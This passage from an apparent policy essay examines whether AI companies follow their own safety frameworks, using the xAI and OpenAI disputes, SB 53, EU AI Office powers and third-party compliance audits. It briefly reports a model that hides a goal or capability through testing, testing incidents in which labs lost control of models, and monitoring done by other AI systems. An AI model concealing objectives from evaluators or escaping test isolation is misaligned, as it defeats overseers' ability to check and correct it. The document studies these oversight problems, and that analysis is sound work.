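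The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses so that each company controlled the evidence about itself. This treats the companies equally, but a broken promise exposed by a journalist wouldn't lower a score. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so it predates most of the safety frameworks now in force.

Some commitments were so vague that the scorers struggled to apply them. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.51, assuming both gave points about as often as the final scores do. The whole team then discussed the disagreements. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

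### Promises to publish

Promises to publish are the easiest for outsiders to check. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July 2025 that the company had released Grok 4 without a system card. Critics also accused xAI of doing no safety testing before release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied that it was "false" to suggest xAI hadn't tested for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*.

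Both sides could have been right. Anyone could see there was no system card, but without published results, outsiders could not check whether xAI had run the tests or what it had found.

xAI published a safety policy in August 2025, then almost immediately broke it by releasing a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Drew based this on the company's own documents. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, so breaking the policy did not carry the penalties that it could carry now.

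OpenAI has faced a similar complaint under that law. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can look for the assessments, but they would still need to establish what OpenAI had promised to publish and when.

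### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier allegation by the Midas Project was harder to resolve because it concerned safeguards inside OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company classified as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do significant harm. The framework requires extra safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the classification triggered this requirement, that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release, and that the company had therefore violated SB 53.

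OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

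The two sides disagree first about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. If the framework originally required safeguards for every model with high cyber capability, the system card narrowed that commitment, which would be a material change made outside the framework. Writing a criterion that stated when the safeguards apply might have exposed the problem earlier, because two careful readers would probably have stated that condition differently.

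Even if OpenAI's reading of the wording is correct, it is still unclear how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders can run those benchmarks but can't examine the internal judgements OpenAI cites.

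When Nolan asked, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. The episode shows that even a company's clear legal duty to follow its own framework can be hard to enforce when the company interprets the framework and holds most of the evidence.

### When a stated control fails

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their model-testing environments had been less isolated than intended. Isolation is a basic precaution in tests of dangerous capabilities because it is meant to prevent a test from affecting other people's computers. In OpenAI's case, the failure affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

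A company's practice can differ from its documents even when nobody knowingly wrote anything untrue. Suppose a company writes, "We test cyber capabilities in an isolated environment," after the author checked with the engineers, who had designed the environment to be isolated. The statement will still be false if a wrong setting or a weakness in the design means the environment isn't isolated. App developers can get into the same position when they don't know what another company's code sends from their apps.

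California's Attorney General takes a much harsher view of OpenAI's conduct. In November 2026 he sued the company under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and missed or ignored signs of trouble. The allegations are unproven. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

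Whether OpenAI's statements were honest mistakes or deceptive depends on what its staff knew at the time. A court can order the company to produce evidence of that, but comparing the statements with the failure can show only that the two didn't match.

The incident also raised questions about an unreleased OpenAI model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity needs certain safeguards before development can continue. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project both thought the model appeared to have reached that level. The public learned enough to raise these questions only because the failure had affected another company.

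### What outsiders can record

The difference between the two fields comes down largely to where the conduct takes place:

| Conduct | Mobile apps | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a promised document | Anyone can look for the policy | Anyone can look for the framework or system card |
| Behaviour of the released product | Anyone can run the app and record what it sends | Anyone with access can test how the model responds |
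| Decisions before release | The company knows, but privacy policies contain few promises about them | The company knows which tests it ran and why it accepted the risk |
| Activity on the company's own systems | The company knows how it stores, deletes and passes on data | The company knows how it protects model weights and uses unreleased models |
| Failures | Some are visible in the app's traffic | Most are visible only to the company, unless they affect somebody else |

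Privacy researchers have been able to work at scale because many promises in privacy policies concern data leaving a device that the researchers control. They can't observe what happens to the data after it reaches the developer's server. Andow and colleagues found 35 apps that sent data only to their own developers, under policies that allowed the developers to share it with third parties. AppCensus couldn't have recorded any such sharing, because the data would have passed directly between the companies' servers.

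Outsiders can't check most of the important promises in a safety framework, though they can test some claims about a released model, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. Futurism reported that an anonymous researcher who tested Grok 4 this way said it appeared to have "no meaningful safety guardrails". That is evidence about the released product, but it doesn't show which evaluations xAI had run before release.

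This also limits what can be concluded from the AI cases as a group. Andow and colleagues could calculate a rate because they applied the same test to every app and counted the ones that passed. The AI cases became public through journalists, campaigners, lawsuits and the companies' own disclosures. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies failing to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. But the group was tracking violations, and a list of violations doesn't show how many commitments companies kept. Nobody has published a figure for AI companies comparable to the 42.4% for apps.

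The figure for app privacy policies is not a reliable estimate for AI companies. The apps came from thousands of developers, many of whom probably copied their policies or never checked what data their software sent. There are only a few leading AI companies, and their lawyers and safety teams review their frameworks closely. But their promises are harder to keep, and outsiders are less likely to notice when they are broken, so the rate of mismatch between statements and conduct could be lower or higher than it was for the apps.

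The dispute over OpenAI's tests gives a rare indication of how much a company can leave undisclosed. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public knew of about a third of them. The Attorney General had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which academics and campaigners can't do.

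Sometimes the company doesn't have the record either. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. If so, an inspector who read every internal report during those days might have found nothing about the attack.

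## Why matching text cannot establish practice

Nobody could have learned from OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents that their test environments were less isolated than they had intended. A more capable language model would not have helped, because the problem lies in what the checker is given to read:

1. The provider under examination writes the document.
2. A provider that follows a measure and one that doesn't can publish the same sentence about it.
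3. A checker that reads only that sentence gets the same input from both providers, so it must give both the same result.
4. The result therefore can't show which provider follows the measure.

The third step follows by logic. A checker whose result depends only on the sentence must give identical sentences the same result, however sophisticated it is. A language model may answer differently when asked twice, but that variation has nothing to do with either company's conduct. A company's name might also lead the model to use bad press from its training data, but that would be uncited evidence from outside the document, which is an error in a coverage check.

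The second step is easier to dispute because it shows only that the two providers *can* publish the same sentence. How strong the evidence is depends on how often companies that ignore a measure claim to follow it. If they rarely did, the claim would still be good evidence, though not proof.

### How much a statement is worth

In a hypothetical group of 200 providers, half follow a certain measure. Of the 100 that follow it, 95 say so in their frameworks. Of the 100 that don't, 80 also say they do, perhaps because the Code calls for such a passage or because they intended to follow the measure when they wrote the passage.

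| | State that they follow it | Say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the measure | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Don't follow it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

Before opening a framework, a reader should put the chance that its provider follows the measure at 50%. Afterwards:

chance if the statement is there = 95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 54%

chance if it is missing = 5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

Finding the statement raises the estimate by four points, while not finding it lowers it by thirty. A text check is therefore much better at raising doubts than at removing them. Even the 20% assumes that providers with good practice have little reason to keep quiet, but they do have reason to withhold details of how they protect model weights.

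Getting more of the good providers to publish would hardly help. If all 100 of them made the statement, the 54% would rise only to 56%. The share of the other providers that make it matters far more:

| Providers that don't follow the measure but say they do | Chance if the statement is there | Chance if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

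In the first row, both groups publish the statement equally often, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Public criteria make this case more likely, because any company can add a missing sentence.

Counting statements doesn't solve the problem either, because they aren't independent evidence when one team has worked through the Code's measures and written a sentence for each. A company that would write one of these sentences regardless of its conduct would probably write the others too. If ten such statements were independent, together they would raise the estimated probability that a company generally follows its framework from 50% to about 85%, but the increase is smaller when they aren't.

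### Five ways text and practice part

In these invented examples of declared-practice gaps, only the first company has clearly gone back on its word:

| Type of gap | What the company has written | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unkept promise | "Outside experts will have twenty business days with each new model." | The company brings the release forward, and the experts get six days |
| Unnoticed failure | "We test cyber capabilities in an isolated environment." | A wrong setting leaves the environment connected to the internet |
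| Vague promise | "We monitor our models closely during testing." | Another AI system scans some of the logs |
| Outdated report | "We encrypt all copies of our model weights." | This was true in March, but in June a team made an unencrypted copy |
| Unpublished good practice | Nothing | The company hires people to attack its systems every month |

Scanning some of the logs is a form of monitoring, so the company has technically kept its vague promise. A reader who pictured engineers watching a screen added that detail. The example is realistic. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

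Companies may have good reasons not to publish what they do. California's SB 53 lets them redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A coverage check would rank these companies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. It would give full marks to the first, second and fourth companies, perhaps half marks to the third, and zero to the company that tests its security every month.

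### Decoupling

Sociologists described this separation of policy from work long before AI companies had safety frameworks. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal policies and procedures to satisfy laws, professional norms and public opinion, even though these policies seem to have little effect on daily work. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves.

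The rules are general, though, and many particular cases don't fit them. Enforcing the rules strictly would disrupt the work, and inspecting the work closely would create a record of the inconsistencies. Organisations therefore tend to let their formal structure and their work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, inspect it lightly and make their goals "ambiguous or vacuous". Organisations in the same industry can then have similar formal structures but do quite different work.

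Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that it depends on people trusting their colleagues to do their jobs, and that committed staff often make things work informally. They also expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, for example, but it is harder to tell from a high-school graduate whether the school did its job. A released model is somewhat like the car, because anyone with access can test it, but it is harder to tell from the model what precautions the company took before release.

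The accounting scholar Michael Power is known for criticising audits that become rituals, in which organisations learn to produce what auditors can check. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) argues that keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to go on producing such records. Staff who see a safety framework scored every year could similarly learn which sentences score well.

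There is little direct evidence of decoupling at AI companies. Zhu tests it against structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan argued that specialisation kept each part of the organisation from seeing how far the whole had strayed from its own rules. Structural secrecy would leave gaps in a company's changelogs, but those gaps would not hide weakenings more than other changes. Decoupling would make weakenings harder to see. Zhu found that they were harder to see under the strict rule, but hardly at all under the lenient one. Even the strict result concerns only how companies describe changes to their promises, and they might still keep those promises.

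### Does legal risk keep companies honest?

Companies are less likely to make a false statement if it can lead to a lawsuit, so statements that carry this risk are better evidence. California's SB 53 is the best example of such a risk. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company publishes a promise to give outside experts twenty days but gives them six, the promise is evidence against the company.

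The law exempts a statement from the ban if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption doesn't extend to the duty to comply with the framework. A company that wrongly believed its test environment was isolated might be excused for saying so, yet still be liable if it had promised isolation in its framework.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, and under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* only the Attorney General can sue. If a company thought it had a 5% chance of being caught and fined, its expected penalty per violation would be at most $50,000. Delaying a major release could easily cost more. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and late amendments reduced it and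 added the good-faith exemption.

Other pressures may matter more than the fine. Violations can add up, and customers may leave a company that a court has found to be misleading them. Employees can also expose a broken promise, and Kodama and Chen explain that the law protects California-based staff from retaliation if they report that their employer has violated its published safety policy.

A bigger weakness is that each company writes the promises it has to keep. The founder of the Midas Project described SB 53's minimum to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the description can be loose. One contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong discussion, worried that the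 ban on misleading statements would make companies avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

A company can also drop a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found a strict silent revision rate of 60% for the three revisions made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five made after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it made companies more open. New York's RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks from January 2027, which may leave less room for loose wording.

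SB 53 also doesn't cover every provider subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules. Its framework duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A Californian framework doesn't have to cover harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code requires providers to address.

Older laws can also punish misleading safety claims. California's Attorney General relies on them in a lawsuit that alleges OpenAI misled the public and failed to comply with its own internal policies. If the court agrees, every AI company will have more reason to check its safety claims before publishing them.

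But the case began with a cyberattack on another company, not with someone reading OpenAI's documents. California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General complains that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which left even a state with legal powers reading the company's own account.

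Legal risk therefore works best at deterring companies from knowingly breaking specific promises. It also gives them a reason to look for failures they haven't noticed, but it can't ensure that they find them. The California Legislature didn't expect publication to be enough either, and wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

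### Are specific statements harder to fake?

Compare two invented passages:

- "We involve outside experts in our testing."
- "From 2 to 27 March 2026, the Northfield Institute tested this model for biological risks with its safeguards removed. The institute's report is on its website."

A company that had done no outside testing would be much less likely to publish the second passage. Some companies that had done outside testing would also leave it out, perhaps because the institute wanted to stay anonymous. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies with good practice would publish a passage like this, but only 6 of 100 companies without good practice would. If the initial estimate is again 50%, finding the passage would raise it to 60 / 66, or about 91%, while not finding it would lower the estimate only to 40 / 134, or about 30%. A specific statement is therefore better evidence of good practice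 than the general statement in the first example, but its absence is weaker evidence of bad practice.

Detail alone doesn't make a passage hard to fake. "On 3 March our security committee reviewed access to every copy of the weights" is precise and dated, but no outsider could contradict it, and a language model can write any number of such sentences. The passage about the institute is hard to fake because the institute's staff would know if it were false and readers can look for the report, so anyone who relies on the passage for that reason is relying on the institute.

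Even claims that anyone can test are often wrong, as Andow and colleagues found with app privacy policies. The possibility of being checked does little to prevent false statements if developers don't know what their own software does or don't expect anyone to look.

### Can writing a procedure change what people do?

Someone who has to write "The Chief Risk Officer approves every release" must first find out whether that is true. If it isn't, the company may decide to make it true. Once the rule exists, an engineer who is uneasy about a release can point to it.

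The habits that produce records for an auditor could also make people more careful. Power's 2021 model allows for this, since he concludes that auditing doesn't inherently undermine the value of the work and may add to it.

In the first example, suppose that a quarter of the 80 providers that made the statement without following the measure began to follow it after publishing. Then 115 of the 175 providers with the statement would be following it, or 66% instead of 54%. The figure of a quarter is invented, and finding the real share would require comparing providers' conduct before and after publication.

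The effect probably depends on how the sentence came to be written. Managers who argued over a procedure for a month are likely to remember it, but if a language model added the sentence overnight to close a gap a checker had flagged, nobody may have asked whether it was true. This is a good argument for requiring companies to write their procedures down, but a checker still can't tell from the text which companies follow them.

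### What a text check can establish

A text check can show that a required disclosure is missing, such as the EU's public training summary. SB 53 also requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law allows a developer to put these summaries in its system card. If they are in neither the card nor any other public document, the developer hasn't met that duty, however good its testing was.

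A checker can also find contradictions in the text. If a framework states that a board committee approves every release, but a system card reports that the head of research alone approved this one, either the company broke its rule or one of the documents is wrong. The checker can't tell which, but can ask the company.

A checker can find vague promises by trying to describe conduct that would break each one. Giving experts six days would break a promise to give them twenty, but nothing would break "We may consult external experts". A regulator can use a list of the promises that no conduct could break to see where a framework offers nothing to enforce.

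Finally, a text check gives investigators a baseline for judging conduct. To show that a company broke a promise, an investigator needs the exact wording in force at the time. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every silent change as the new baseline. Suppose a company's framework promised outside experts twenty days, but the company gave them six in March and changed the promise to "adequate time" in May. An investigator who read only the May version might see nothing wrong.

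## Obtaining evidence of practice

An investigator who has the exact wording of a promise still has to find out what the company did. Most of the evidence for this is inside the company, in access logs, test results, internal messages and the memories of its staff. The AI Office can demand some of it by law, but an independent reviewer can see it only if the company agrees.

### What the AI Office can demand

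Acting for the Commission, the AI Office can request information, evaluate models, require measures and impose fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. These powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. Take the earlier example of a company that promised outside experts twenty business days with a new model but gave them six:

| Article | What the AI Office can do | How it could use the power here |
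|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for the contract with the experts and the logs that show when their access began |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | Run the tests that the first experts had no time for |
| 93 | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Require more testing |
| 101 | Fine the company | Penalise a false answer about the dates, or the short testing itself if it broke the Act |

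Only an evaluation under Article 92 lets the AI Office produce its own evidence. Under Article 91, the company finds and supplies the records, and the AI Office may not notice if some are missing. But under Article 101, intentionally or negligently failing to answer a request or supplying incorrect information is itself a ground for a fine. The risk of a fine makes a company's answer to the AI Office better evidence than a sentence in its system card, although it is still the company's own account.

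*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates a model. It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

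These rights are much stronger than those outside testers usually get, but they concern the model and the systems around it. An evaluator with access to the hosting infrastructure might be able to see whether the weights are encrypted today. To learn who approved a release in March, the AI Office would probably have to request emails and minutes under Article 91.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. This could complicate appointments, because the organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models often gained it by working with the companies that make them. The regulation doesn't exclude such experts automatically, and the Commission can also appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly.

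The Commission can order interim measures before it completes an investigation if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and an apparent breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Before it can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can reopen a closed case if the company's information proves to have been incomplete or misleading.

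It is less clear how far these powers reach before a model's release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could therefore argue that the duties in Articles 53 and 55 don't yet apply to a model it has only tested internally. At least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so this argument would matter in the kind of case that has caused the most alarm.

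### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Other reports give later dates, but they seem to describe announcements of the same requests. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Huxiu gives 29 August, the day Virkkunen publicly confirmed the requests, and the Commission discussed them with the press on 1 September.

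Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of the Commission's questions. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Most of these questions are about the companies' conduct, and a reader could not have answered them from the companies' frameworks.

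The Commission sent a separate set of requests, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said that it had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Missing summaries, which anyone could have discovered by looking for them, therefore led to formal requests.

Some reports merge the two sets. Borak (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models, which could suggest that all of them had to explain how they protect model weights. Mätzler's account fits Euractiv's better, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

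The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients of its requests. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no request about safety because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so the lack of a request doesn't mean that the Commission was satisfied with a company. Receiving a request doesn't imply wrongdoing. An AFP report, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

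Little is known about the replies. The Commission's spokesman gave AFP no details of its discussions with the companies, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect much of what the companies send. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

### Who would carry out the inspections

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people. The two figures may have been counted differently and don't necessarily show that the unit shrank.

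The chapter's chairs expected 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, so 36 people would amount to between two and seven for each provider. These people would have to read the Model Reports and follow up serious incidents as well as test models. Appointing outside experts would help. But Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that proper testing needs highly qualified people and enough time.

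The AI Office can rely partly on other people to report problems. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An employee who knows about an unencrypted copy of the weights could tell inspectors where to look, which might save them weeks of searching.

Hungary has proposed going much further. In an informal discussion paper published in October, it suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that these experts could join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, repeated the proposal on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels, arguing that voluntary commitments from companies weren't enough.

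Experts inside the laboratory could see a test environment before it failed, whereas an information request comes afterwards. They would also be present before a model's release, when it is least clear whether the Act applies. But the proposal isn't law, and a unit of 36 people couldn't place a team in every laboratory and still do its other work.

Companies can also grant such access voluntarily, or withhold it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. She considers access necessary but insufficient, because the evaluators would still judge the company largely by criteria it had chosen. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which a company has to make a value judgement, and that companies disclose what they decided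 at each one.

### Compliance reviews

A company can also hire an independent party to check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a review could work, drawing on practice in finance, aviation and other industries.

A compliance review differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risks. A company with an undemanding framework can easily pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review.

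Vague promises also make it harder to obtain evidence of practice. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and suggest replacing such wording with conditions that would trigger a consultation.

#### Who does the review

None of the obvious candidates has all the necessary skills:

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness |
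|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Long experience of compliance reviews and confidential material | Little knowledge of the most advanced AI |
| AI evaluation organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research | Deep knowledge of these models | No experience of compliance reviews |
| Consulting firms | Risk management in many industries | Little experience of AI or compliance reviews |
| AI audit firms | Some experience of both AI and compliance | Limited security for sensitive information |
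| Security audit firms | Testing systems and protecting secrets | Little knowledge of the most advanced AI |
| Law firms | Gathering evidence and interviewing people | Little technical knowledge |

Homewood and colleagues suggest combining reviewers, such as an accounting firm and an evaluation organisation. The company under review usually pays the reviewers, which gives them a reason to be lenient if they want to keep the client. An evaluation organisation that also sells model tests to the company has a further conflict of interest.

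#### Records and interviews

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four groups, according to how close it is to the work. For the promise of twenty days, the groups might contain:

| Type of source | Example | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, board minutes | Who was responsible for arranging the testing |
| Procedural | Approval emails, internal reports | When managers approved the release, and what they knew about the testing |
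| Operational | Interviews with staff, questions to the outside experts | When the experts began, and why the time was cut |
| Technical | System logs | When the experts' accounts were opened and used |

A reviewer who sees only the structural sources learns how the company intends to govern itself, which is little more than a reader of its framework knows. The "minimalist" version of the review would use only these sources, which Homewood and colleagues acknowledge give limited assurance. The easiest improvement would be to ask the outside experts for their dates, since asking another organisation exposes few of the company's secrets.

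Interviews can uncover things nobody wrote down. Staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management, but they may hold back because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to gain financially from a release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions about what employees may disclose. A reviewer can also compare interviews with the logs, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

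Wider access creates security risks. A reviewer who copies security plans onto a poorly protected computer gives attackers another way to get them. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit the risk by showing the most sensitive records only in a supervised room and logging what each reviewer opens.

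#### Grading and disclosure

The simplest method is to grade each promise directly, perhaps as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. The results are easy to understand, but two reviewers may interpret a vague promise differently.

Alternatively, the company can turn each promise into controls, which are specific procedures or safeguards that a reviewer can test. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The controls for this promise include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records a yes or no for each. This leaves less to interpretation, but if the company or a firm it hired wrote weak controls, the company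 could pass every test and still break the promise. Readers therefore need to see the controls as well as the results.

A third method grades how reliably the company carries out a process, usually on a five-level scale. In Homewood and colleagues' example, a company that hardly forecasts its models' capabilities is at level 1. At level 3, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. This method is better suited to continuing work than to a numerical promise, such as giving the experts twenty days, which a company either keeps or doesn't.

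The company can then publish nothing, announce that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report with the changes it plans to make. An announcement without a result provides almost no evidence, because a company that failed the review could make the same one. Homewood and colleagues' most thorough option is to publish a summary, give important outsiders the detailed results in confidence, and repeat the review every year. They also suggest delaying some releases until the company complies in key areas.

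### Completed reviews and levels of assurance

According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42 had committed by 2025 to commissioning such reviews. The completed outside check they mention is narrower. It certified that Anthropic met ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate doesn't show that Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, or that its security would stop a particular attacker. Technology companies commonly advertise such certificates but keep the audit reports confidential.

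Readers also need to know how thorough a review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. The audits it proposes are broader than compliance reviews, because auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status |
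|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| 2 | Auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
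| 4 | Auditors have enough access to rule out deception that would change their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of the company's computing use and governance, and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more access at higher levels. To protect the most sensitive material, a company might show it to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises.

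If only the fourth level can rule out serious deception, any audit possible today assumes to some extent that the company isn't hiding anything important. The lower levels are still useful, because many failures are accidents that the company would also like to find, such as a misconfigured test environment. But an audit report should state its level, so that readers don't assume there was no problem just because the auditors found none in what they were shown.

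Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, a finding about the security of one data centre should no longer apply once the company moves to another.

### Testing the model

Testing a model can provide evidence without access to anyone's records. COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for language models, links requirements in the AI Act to test results. Such benchmarks show how a model behaves, but they can't show how carefully its developer assessed the risks before release or who can copy its weights.

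A test result also depends on choices that may not be obvious from the score. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which could mean that it was unable to do the task or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Counting them as failures would have made the model look less capable, even with the same answers. OpenAI's choice risks overestimating the model but avoids missing a dangerous ability. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, and OpenAI disclosed it.

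Testing works best for showing that something is present. One successful attempt to get instructions for a cyberattack proves that the model can provide them. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is much harder, because a model that conceals one throughout the tests produces the same test results as a model without one.

### The audit gap

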